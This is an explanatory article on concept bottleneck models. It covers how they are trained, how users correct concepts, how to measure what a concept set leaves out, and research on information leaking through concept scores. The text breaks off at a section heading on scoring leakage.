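# Are explanations useful when they name only some of the concepts behind a prediction?

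## How a model explains itself with concepts, and what makes an explanation partial

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first scores properties that people can name and check, such as "black wings" or "striped chest", then uses those scores to predict a label, such as a bird's species. Each property is a concept, and the full list is the model's concept set. A user can read the scores as an explanation of the prediction, or change a score and see whether the label changes. Researchers have built such models for bird photographs, knee X-rays, skin lesions and suspicious emails. Much of the interest in these models is in medicine, where a doctor would work alongside the model.

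Suppose a CBM labels a photograph "American crow" and its explanation is "black wings, large". Both concepts are correct. But a common raven is also large and has black wings, so if the model reliably separates crows from ravens, it must have used something that the explanation does not name. It might have used the shape of the tail, or it might have used the landscape behind the bird, which a birdwatcher would not accept as a reason. The user learns something, since wings and size rule out most species, but does not learn how the model told the crow from a raven. An explanation like this is partial because it names only some of what the prediction depended on.

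### Two parts and three ways to train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and its usual form. Models from 2009 already used named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. The 2020 paper showed how to turn such a network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its own concept.

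They tried this on two tasks. One was grading the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. They kept 112 of the attributes. CUB has since become the standard benchmark for CBMs.

The concept encoder, g, takes the input x (here, the pixels) and returns one score per concept. The label predictor, f, takes those scores and returns the label, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The scores are the only information f receives about the picture, which is why they are called a "bottleneck". In the bird model, g was a large image network and f was a single linear layer, which gives each species a weighted sum of the concept scores, so anyone can look up how much "black wings" counts towards "American crow". The knee model's label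 predictor was a small three-layer network, whose weights are much harder to interpret.

Each training example consists of an input x, the correct concept values c and the correct label y. People have to supply the concept values for training only; afterwards the model predicts them. Training then has two errors to reduce. The concept loss, L_c, measures how far the scores are from the annotated values, and the task loss, L_y, measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes:

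- Independent training fits g to the concept loss and, separately, fits f to the task loss with the true concept values as its input. The label predictor meets predicted scores only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, and then fits f on the scores that g produces, so that f can adapt to g's typical errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_c(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. With a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

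Only joint training uses errors in the predicted label to adjust the concept scores, which helps accuracy. On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. But joint training also gives reason to doubt the scores, because it favors any change to them that improves the label prediction, whether or not they become better measures of their concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, questioned whether jointly trained models predict from the concepts alone. They suggested that independent training might be the only method that achieves what CBMs were designed to do.

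### Hard and soft scores

The form of the scores also matters. A hard score is 1 if the concept is present, such as a striped chest, and 0 if it is absent. A soft score is graded, and may be a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, an unbounded number that a fixed function converts into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 to about 0.9.

A hard concept score is either 0 or 1, so it records only whether the concept is present. Soft scores of 0.91 and 0.87 both mean "probably striped", but the label predictor can respond to the difference between them. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a hard CBM as one whose label predictor is trained on true concept values and takes only zeros and ones as input. The model makes a prediction by averaging the label predictor's outputs over the possible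 combinations of concept values, weighting each combination by the probability the concept encoder gives it.

The meaning of "soft CBM" varies slightly between papers. Havasi and colleagues call a CBM soft if it passes on probabilities, regardless of how it was trained. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for jointly trained models that use probabilities, and call those that use logits "logit CBMs". Anyone comparing results across papers should check how the models were trained.

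### Correcting a concept

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes the label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a CBM that separates two species of sparrow by six concepts, including "white throat", "warm-colored eyebrow" and "striped chest". In the example, the concept encoder misses the striped chest and the label is wrong. The user sees the stripes in the photograph and sets that concept to "present". The concept encoder does not run again, but the label predictor recomputes the label from the new value and the five old ones, and the label is now right.

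When concepts are represented as logits, there is no natural number to fill in for "present", because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues filled in the 95th percentile of the concept's training-data logits for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected related bird concepts together, because a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering separate questions about red, black and brown.

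Besides correcting mistakes, a radiologist who already knows that a patient has bone spurs can give the model this fact as a hint. A user can also ask whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the score for a narrowed joint space were low. The answer is about the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the predicted grade, even if causing swelling in a healthy knee would not lead to arthritis.

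A model's intervenability is how much its label prediction improves as more concepts are set to their true values. In Koh and colleagues' simulations on knee X-rays, which used the dataset's annotations in place of human corrections, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The improvement also depended on how the model was trained. The independent model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best with all ten, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when concepts were set to their true values, because its label predictor had come to rely on scores that no longer matched the concepts well.

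### What the concept set leaves out

Two ideas from information theory make it possible to say exactly what a list of concepts lacks, and a coin is enough to explain both. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because the guess "heads" is usually right. (The formula is H = −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over the outcomes, with p the probability of each.)

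Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone reports the result of a fair coin toss but misreports one toss in ten. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A sharp photograph of the coin would remove the remaining 0.47 bits. This is the information the photograph adds to the report, written I(Y;X|C), where Y is the face of the coin, X is the photograph and C is the report.

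Let Y be the species, X the photograph of the bird and C the true values of the named concepts. A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is above zero, which means that the photograph contains information about the species that the concepts lack. If "black wings, large" narrows the species to crow or raven, and the two are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains, which a clear photograph removes. This quantity is harder to calculate for real images, and estimating it requires specialized methods.

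Most concept sets are probably incomplete. Annotating every training example with many concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. Sometimes the missing concept is not visible in the input from which people drew the others. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that pathologists routinely extract from a biopsy, such as tumour grade. None of these concepts covers whether the cancer has spread, which matters a great deal for treatment.

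Leakage is information used in the prediction that goes beyond what the named concepts mean. It can reach the label by two routes. The first is through the concept scores themselves. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that soft scores can carry more information than the concepts they stand for. The second is through a side channel, a separate route from the input to the label predictor that the builder can add and that has no human-understood meaning. In a Hybrid CBM, the side channel is a set of extra unlabelled units beside the concept scores. A strict model is a CBM whose label predictor can use only the values of the named concepts.

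In 2020, Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel for incomplete concept sets, but noted that it may also carry information about the concept a user is correcting. The correction then no longer acts on that concept alone.

### The dispute over partial explanations

Many researchers hold that once a model uses unnamed information, its concepts no longer explain its predictions. Debot and Marra (2025) put this most sharply in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They call a prediction "representation interpretable" only if it derives exclusively from interpretable units of information, and by their definition a side channel's units never are. In their hypothetical example, a side channel has a single unit that holds the label, followed by a linear layer. Every weight can be inspected, yet the concepts play no part in the prediction. They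 still consider interpretability a matter of degree, with a model being more interpretable the less it relies on its side channel.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make a similar case about leakage inside the scores in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training a score to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other things, so the concept cannot fully account for the score, and changing the score may change those other things too. Parisini and colleagues use their cancer example to show the practical consequence. If the scores contain hidden signs that the cancer has spread, the clinician cannot properly supervise the recommendation, and cannot safely correct the tumour grade because the correction may change the output for reasons unrelated to grade.

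The reply came in a June 2026 position paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but objects to treating all of it as harmful. The field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability, so the charge that leaky models are "uninterpretable" is hard to test. When the concept set is incomplete, a strict model can also give only partial explanations, and it loses accuracy. "Partial explanations are useful explanations", Espinosa Zarlenga argues, because experts use the same concepts to explain their own reasoning, sometimes also partially. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends benign leakage, which supplies what the concept set lacks while each named concept keeps its own role in the prediction.

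Strict models and models with a side channel leave different things out of their explanations. In a strict model with hard scores, two photographs with the same concept values get the same label, so the concepts account for everything the label predictor did. They do not account for why the bird is in fact a crow and not a raven. With a side channel, the explanation omits part of what the output depended on. Someone checking whether a model relies on the background of the photograph should worry much more about this second omission, though it may not matter to someone who mainly wants the right species.

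Strictness also does not give a complete explanation all the way back to the pixels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a score for "curved beak" may respond to species cues elsewhere in the picture. The user would then be wrong about what "curved beak" meant, even if the label predictor used only concept scores. They agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage is acceptable, but want to know where the extra information comes from before calling it benign.

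The two camps have since moved closer together. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues had already recommended a side channel where accuracy has priority and partial explanations are enough, and a way to predict without it where the user must know every concept that contributed. In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, one of Parisini's co-authors, worked together on *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the proposed conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that a correction improves the prediction. It also stresses that real users will correct only a few concepts out of many. The debate is now less about whether unnamed information is bad than about how to make it harmless.

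### Four senses of "useful"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "useful", which covers at least four different things here.

An explanation can be useful because it shows the user what the prediction depended on. Explanations from Debot and Marra's imagined model show none of this, even if all the concept scores are correct. Checking whether an explanation is useful in this way means finding out how much the label depends on information that the explanation does not name.

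A user may be able to correct a model's prediction even when its explanation is partial. A model might separate crows from ravens by a side channel, so that its explanation leaves out something important, and still respond correctly when someone corrects the wing colour. Corrections can also fail when the explanation is complete, if the label predictor uses only the concepts but has learned to use them badly.

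Both of these are properties of the model, and researchers can test them without users, as the field has largely done. Margeloiu and colleagues list three aims for CBMs: seeing which concepts matter for the label, predicting the label from the concepts alone, and improving the prediction by putting in the concepts' true values. A dataset with annotated concepts is enough to check all three.

An accurate explanation does not help a user decide better if the user cannot judge whether the concept is present, or never looks. Bogani and colleagues therefore gave groups of participants different amounts of support, from no help to a full set of concepts that they could change, and compared how often each group classified the items correctly.

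Espinosa Zarlenga's appeal to experts adds another standard, that a model's explanation should be as good as an expert's. Applying it requires evidence of how much a radiologist or a birdwatcher leaves out when explaining a judgement, and whether a model leaves out the same kinds of things.

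## Measuring what the concept set leaves out

Suppose a model identifies bird species from photographs, and its concept set includes "striped chest" but not "yellow eyebrow". Leaving out the eyebrow matters only if it helps to tell species apart, and a model can make up for the omission only if the photographs show the eyebrow. Researchers use two definitions of an incomplete concept set, and only one depends on what the photographs show.

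### Two definitions of incompleteness

Espinosa Zarlenga judges incompleteness by I(Y;X|C), the information that the photograph adds to the concepts. Verghese and colleagues count a concept set as incomplete when H(Y|C) is above zero. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the species that remains for someone who knows the concepts, whether or not a photograph could remove it. One equation connects the two quantities:

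I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both the concepts and the photograph. The bird may be half hidden, for example, or two species may differ only in their song. No model that works from photographs can remove this uncertainty, which H(Y|C) includes and I(Y;X|C) leaves out.

In their theory, Verghese and colleagues assume that the label depends only on listed and unlisted concepts, and that an ideal model could read all of them from the input. Under that assumption, the last term is zero and the definitions agree. But they add random noise to the labels in their simulated data, which breaks the assumption. H(Y|C) would then stay above zero even if the list included every relevant concept. Real labels nearly always contain some noise, so nearly every real concept set is incomplete by this definition, and it is more useful to know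 how much the input could add.

### An example with two features

Take two features that are independent of each other, each found in half of all birds: a striped chest, C, which is on the list, and a yellow eyebrow, U, which is not. A bird belongs to species A only if it has both, so a quarter of the birds are A. Before anyone knows anything about a bird, the uncertainty about whether it is an A is

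H(Y) = −¼·log₂(¼) − ¾·log₂(¾) = 0.811 bits.

Now someone reports whether the chest is striped. A plain chest rules out A, leaving no uncertainty. A striped chest leaves "A" and "not A" equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Plain and striped chests each occur half the time, so H(Y|C) = ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5 bits. The report carries I(Y;C) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, or 38% of the information needed to tell whether the bird is A.

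How much the photograph can add depends on what it shows. If it shows both features, it removes the remaining uncertainty, and I(Y;X|C) is 0.5 bits. If every photographer stood behind the bird, no picture shows an eyebrow and I(Y;X|C) is 0. If a random half of the pictures show it, the value is 0.25 bits. H(Y|C) is 0.5 bits in all three cases, but a builder should respond to them differently. When the pictures show the eyebrow, adding "yellow eyebrow" to the concept list or adding a side channel can improve the predictions. When they don't, the model can't score the new concept, and only better pictures or a user who saw the bird can supply its value.

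Measured by accuracy, however, the same list adds nothing. For a plain chest, the guess "not A" is always right. For a striped chest, either guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from C alone is therefore 75%, which is what someone would get by always answering "not A" without looking at the bird. Knowing whether the chest is striped changes the probability of A from 25% to either 0 or 50%, but it never makes A the better guess, so it doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who judged the list by accuracy would discard "striped chest", even though it lets a user rule out species A for half of all birds.

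### The ceiling test

Nobody can calculate these entropies exactly for real photographs, so the practical test compares accuracies. The builder trains a label predictor on the annotated concept values, without a concept encoder, and tests it on new examples. Its accuracy estimates the best that any model can do with these concepts alone. The builder then trains an unconstrained network to predict the label directly from the input. If that network is more accurate than the label predictor, the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack.

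The unconstrained network should have the same capacity as the concept model, or the gap between them will partly reflect their difference in size. Espinosa Zarlenga did this by taking a Hybrid CBM with 500 extra units and setting the weight of the concept loss to zero, so that the network keeps the architecture of a concept model but isn't trained to predict the concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports both accuracies for four tasks. Two use FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, one with a shorter concept list and the other with a longer one. Another uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to predict whether a person is smiling from seven other facial attributes.

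| Task | Concepts | Label predictor on true concepts | Unconstrained network | Ordinary CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, shorter list | 8 | 60.0% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| Clothing, longer list | 11 | 100% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 112 | 100% | 74.9% | 73.8% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 7 | 84.5% | 78.5% | 79.3% |

The shorter clothing list is incomplete because its concepts sort the ten kinds of item into only six groups. For example, "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A predictor that uses only these concepts can do no better than name one kind per group, so it can get at most six kinds out of ten right, a ceiling of 60%. Adding three concepts about the season separates the kinds within each group and raises the ceiling to 100%. The ordinary CBM reaches 91% with the shorter list, 31 points above that list's ceiling. It has no side channel, so the extra accuracy must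 come from leakage through the concept scores.

In the other rows the ceiling is higher than the accuracy of the unconstrained network, which is possible because annotators supplied the true concept values while the network had to work from pixels. A negative gap therefore does not show that the concept set is complete, although a positive gap does show that it is incomplete. The seven facial attributes still give the wrong answer for about 15% of faces, and a photograph of the mouth might well provide enough information to classify some of those correctly.

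A more direct test follows from the definition. The builder trains one model on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts and the photograph, then compares their cross-entropy on new examples. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. It equals the remaining entropy for a perfect model and is higher for a worse one. The first model's cross-entropy minus the second's estimates I(Y;X|C) in bits. This test would also detect the partial information that accuracy missed in the two-feature example.

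Both tests depend on how well the models learn. Suppose a bird belongs to species B exactly when it has a striped chest or a yellow eyebrow, but not both. The two concepts together determine the species, but a linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right. If all four were equally common, the ceiling would appear to be 75% instead of 100%, and the builder would look for a missing concept that does not exist. Kalampalikis and colleagues used linear predictors for their ceilings, as many CBMs do. Trying a more flexible predictor on the same concepts shows whether the shortfall comes from the concept list or from the predictor. A weak unconstrained network can instead hide a real gap.

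Noise also distorts the result, and the direction depends on whether the noise is in the concept annotations or the species labels. If annotators misreport the chest of species A for one bird in ten, the information in the concept falls from 0.311 to 0.17 bits, and the amount that a clear photograph adds rises from 0.5 to 0.64 bits, although the list still lacks only the eyebrow. If the chest annotations are correct but one species label in ten is wrong, the two definitions of incompleteness disagree. The concept set becomes more incomplete as measured by H(Y|C), which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 bits because the labels are harder to predict. It becomes less incomplete as measured by I(Y;X|C), which falls from 0.5 to 0.27 bits because much of the remaining uncertainty is now noise that no photograph can remove.

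### Scores for completeness

Comparing concept sets across tasks requires a number on a common scale. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for networks that are already trained. Its concepts are directions in the activations of an intermediate layer. An algorithm finds these directions, and people may then be able to name them. A picture's concept scores, v(x), measure how closely the activations for its different parts match each direction, with weak matches set to zero.

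To see how much of the network's behaviour these scores preserve, Yeh and colleagues train a small network, g, to turn them back into activations for the intermediate layer. The rest of the original network, h, stays as it was and predicts a label from the reconstructed activations. The completeness score is

η = (a_C − a_r) / (a_f − a_r), with a_C = sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))].

Here a_f is the original network's accuracy, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and a_C is the best accuracy that any choice of g can achieve from the concept scores. A score of 1 means the concepts recover all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than chance. In the experiments, g had two layers with 500 hidden units. Keeping h fixed makes the score specific to the network being explained and reduces the computation, since only g has to be trained.

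This score measures what one network used, which can differ from what the task requires. If a network responds only to the chest, "striped chest" alone gets a score of 1, even though the eyebrows are visible in the photographs and matter for the task. Yeh and colleagues also describe a version that drops the original network and measures how well the concepts explain the dataset, which is closer to the ceiling test.

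For a single yes-or-no concept and two possible labels, a_C has a simple form. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that if the network's answers are coded as +1 and −1, then

a_C = ½ + ½·Σ |average answer when C = c| · P(C = c),

summed over the two values of the concept. Take a network that identifies every A correctly. For birds with plain chests its average answer is −1, and for birds with striped chests it is 0, so a_C = ½ + ½·(1·½ + 0·½) = 75%, as before. If random guessing means tossing a coin, the completeness score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If it means always giving the most common answer, the score is 0. Measured in bits, the same concept carried 38% of the information. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated alongside it, especially when some labels are much more common than others.

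The number of concepts missing from an explanation is a poor guide to how much predictive information is missing. In an extreme case from Yeh and colleagues, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts are present, where each concept is independently present with probability one half. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the label, so the score is 0 until the last concept is added, which raises it to 1.

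Verghese and colleagues made the same point less dramatically with bird photographs. They wanted to know whether corrections do more harm when the concept set is less complete, so they needed sets of equal size that left out different amounts. They drew 210 sets of 50 attributes from CUB's full list of 312, favouring the more informative attributes in some draws and the less informative in others. For each set they fitted a linear classifier from the annotated attributes to the 200 species, before training any concept model, and calculated

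Ω = Ĥ(Y|C) / Ĥ(Y).

The numerator is the classifier's lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The denominator is the cross-entropy of a classifier that ignores the attributes and predicts each species in proportion to its frequency. A higher ratio means that the set leaves more unexplained. In the two-feature example, exact entropies would give 0.5/0.811, or 0.62.

The 80 sets they went on to use scored from 0.597 to 0.863. Since CUB has similar numbers of photographs of each species, the lowest and highest scores correspond roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 24 and 97 equally likely species. Verghese and colleagues caution that the score is not literally a fraction of the information. A linear classifier may miss combinations of attributes, and the score cannot separate missing concepts from noisy annotations. Because it estimates H(Y|C), it also includes uncertainty that would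 remain even with the photographs. The score is better suited to ranking concept sets for one task than to judging how complete any of them is.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, uses "completeness" in yet another sense. Its "output completeness" measures how quickly a model's performance drops as the evaluator masks its most useful concepts, and how quickly it recovers as they are restored. A model does well if a few of its concept scores are enough to support its predictions. We can learn little from this about what the concept list lacks, since a model whose scores contain leaked information could also do well.

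### Why the standard bird dataset has no missing concepts

The CUB row in the table above has a ceiling of 100%, even though some of the 200 species are very similar, because of how Koh and colleagues prepared the data. The original annotations describe each photograph separately and are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows have black wings in the annotations, every crow gets "black wings". *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the next step, which removes concepts present in fewer than ten species and reduces the 312 attributes to 112.

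After this step, all photographs of a species have identical concept values, and each species has its own combination. The 112 values therefore determine the species, so H(Y|C) and I(Y;X|C) are both zero whatever the photographs show, and the concept set is complete by construction. Eight yes-or-no values would be enough for this, since their 256 combinations could give every species a separate code. The annotations now describe the species rather than the bird in the picture. A crow with its wings hidden is still labelled as having black wings, and a concept encoder can match that label only by using other cues. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish these "by-class" labels from the original "by-instance" ones and warn that the vote introduces artefacts of its own.

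Results on the processed dataset therefore cannot show how well a method works when concepts are missing. Knee X-rays are a more realistic case, because Koh and colleagues kept separate concept values for each image, and two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga followed earlier work and made an incomplete version of CUB by removing whole groups of concepts. The 112 concepts form 28 groups of mutually exclusive values, such as the possible wing colours. Keeping a random quarter of the groups leaves 22 concepts, and different species can then share the same values. This test is controlled but easier than most real tasks, because the remaining concept values still have no noise within each species. Verghese and colleagues kept the annotations for individual photographs, so their version has noise as well as missing information. Results from these two versions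 of "incomplete CUB" are not directly comparable.

### Can other models supply the missing concepts?

AI models may be able to list and annotate enough concepts when people cannot. In a common approach, a language model proposes concepts for each label, and a vision-language model, trained on pictures and text together, estimates which of them each picture shows. The lists can be much longer than CUB's list of 112 concepts. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, note published lists for the same birds with 370, 723 and more than 2,000 concepts.

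Longer concept lists are not always better descriptions. Even after filtering, the lists for bird photographs included "loud, rasping voice", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". A photograph can't show a bird's voice, so the score for that concept must depend on something else.

To test the annotations, Debole and colleagues gave every method the same expert-written list of concepts and compared the results with human annotations. Quality varied widely between datasets. On CUB, about 97% of the concepts reported by a model called Grounding DINO were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On CelebA, the corresponding figures for the best annotator were 69% and 67%. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, the best annotator's figures were 32% and 30%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the annotators did poorly there because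 artificial scenes are too unlike the pictures they were trained on.

They then trained concept models on these annotations. The table compares a CBM trained on human annotations with two kinds trained on automatic ones: a label-free CBM, which learns from the similarity between a picture and a written concept, and a VLG-CBM, which learns from Grounding DINO's detections. The label score is F1, which combines precision and recall. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model's scores separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. The maximum for both scores is 1.

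| Dataset | Human annotations: label / concepts | Label-free CBM: label / concepts | VLG-CBM: label / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| CUB | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CUB, the label-free model identifies species nearly as well as the human-annotated one, but its concept scores are poor. VLG-CBM has much better concept scores but identifies species less accurately. So good predictions don't show that an automatic concept set has captured what matters, because the scores may carry useful information that has little to do with the concepts they are named after.

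In the original evaluations of several such methods, the concept models still tended to be less accurate than opaque networks. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this to mean that their concept lists lack information, but the gap alone does not establish that. When Debole and colleagues used CUB's 112 concepts, which are complete by construction, VLG-CBM still scored nine points lower than the human-annotated model. Missing concepts cannot explain that difference, so it must come from the annotations or the training method. The original papers reported better accuracy on CUB with their longer lists, and Debole and colleagues suggest that more concepts let more information about the label through. But they also cite findings that a larger bottleneck can raise accuracy even when its concepts are meaningless.

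The ceiling test would normally tell these explanations apart, but it needs true concept values, which an automatically generated list lacks. A label predictor trained on the annotator's scores measures what the scores contain, including any leakage. Measuring the concepts themselves requires people to annotate at least a sample of the pictures.

Better annotators should help, since the ones in this comparison are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues avoided larger models because of their cost. But even a perfect annotator can only check for concepts that have been put into words. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the models may not recognise the relevant concepts in specialised fields, where human annotations are often hardest to get.

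## Detecting hidden information in the concept scores

The clothing classifier described above performed better than its shorter concept list alone would allow because its concept scores leaked additional information. Such leakage can occur even when every concept prediction is correct.

### How one score can carry two features

Take the two-feature birds again, where species A has both a striped chest and a yellow eyebrow but the concept set contains only "striped chest". Suppose the trained concept encoder gives these scores:

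| Chest | Eyebrow | Share of birds | Score for "striped chest" | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Either | 50% | 0.1 | Not A |
| Striped | Yellow | 25% | 0.9 | A |
| Striped | Not yellow | 25% | 0.7 | Not A |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that predicts "A" when the score is above 0.8 also gets every species right, although a predictor using only the true chest values could get at most 75% right. The difference between a score of 0.7 and one of 0.9 depends on the eyebrow, but to a user it looks like a difference in confidence about the chest.

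Now a user looks at each photograph and enters the true value, 1 for a striped chest and 0 for a plain one. Every striped bird then has a score of 1, so the label predictor labels all of them A, which is correct for half of them. Accuracy over all birds falls from 100% to 75%, even though every value the user entered was correct.

Joint training favors scores like these. If both losses are in bits, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.7 for a quarter of the birds adds about 0.09 bits to the average concept loss, while the hidden signal can reduce the label loss by up to 0.5 bits. Using this pair of scores can therefore lower the total loss unless the concept loss is weighted more than five times as heavily as the label loss.

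### How researchers found leakage

Two groups showed in 2021 that trained models behave this way. Margeloiu and colleagues retrained the knee X-ray model with a single concept, once for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's typical error was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts, so a single score carried nearly all the information the full model used.

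Margeloiu and colleagues judged that sequential and independent models did about as well as the oracle, and reasoned that training did not reward these models for learning about the label before the concept layer. But in their results, the sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, which leaves some doubt about sequential training.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested sequential training with concepts that could not help. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false, and a prediction from their true values would be no better than guessing, at 50%. They trained the concept encoder without the odd-or-even labels, then trained a label predictor on the probabilities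 it output. The label predictor got 69% right.

This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. That distance also varies among the other digits, reflecting their overall shape. In this experiment, the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Joint training encourages leakage but isn't required for it, because a label predictor trained on graded scores will use any useful information they contain.

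Concept scores can leak information about the label even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by dividing the space of images at random. The soft scores for these concepts always predicted the label better than their true yes-or-no values did, and as the number of concepts grew, accuracy approached the 99% that a network achieved from the pixels. Accuracy also depended on the form of the score. On a synthetic task where the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, a sequential model reached 95.9% with unbounded scores and 89.5% with scores between 0 and 1.

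Another of their experiments resembles the bird example. The label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, and the model learned only two of them. After joint training, its label predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the true values of the same two concepts. Each concept score also predicted the missing concept with an area of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a score without leakage.

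### Scores that depend on the wrong part of the picture

A concept score can also be correct without depending on the part of the image that shows the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent training did not fix this. They cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models well.

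In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test by blacking out part of a picture and measuring how much each concept score changed. On CUB, an ordinary CBM's score for a concept changed by 0.113 on average when they blacked out the body part that the concept describes, and by 0.107 when they blacked out an unrelated part. In one photograph, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after they hid the tail. The gap was larger on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl", where the two figures were 0.144 and 0.095.

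Bird photographs give a model an easy way to do this, because anyone who recognises a bird's species from its head can infer the colour of its tail. But Raman and colleagues found similar behaviour in generated pictures without this shortcut, where the shape in each position was independent of the others. Their deepest models predicted every concept correctly, yet altering only the irrelevant pixels could move a concept score from one end of its range to the other. Real pictures would rarely contain such extreme alterations. With more realistic changes, models did better if their training data included more combinations of concepts.

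Raman and colleagues treat a concept score's dependence on the wrong part of the image as a separate problem from leakage. If a "tail colour" score depends on the head but contains no information beyond tail colour, no measure of leakage will detect a fault, even though the score will be wrong for a bird with an unusual tail colour.

On CUB, the standard concept labels make both problems likely. Saralajew and colleagues found that the labels shared by a whole species match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Concept accuracy much above 82% is therefore a sign that the encoder is filling in a species' usual features.

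Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true annotations of individual photographs. The best identified 37.5% of birds correctly, while published concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is only a rough limit, because a single crowd worker annotated each picture and made mistakes. But when they restricted the image network to small patches, the accuracy with which they could predict species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the species information in the scores had come from combining evidence across the picture. Even the restricted models often used the head to predict concepts about the wings and tail.

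### Two scores for leakage

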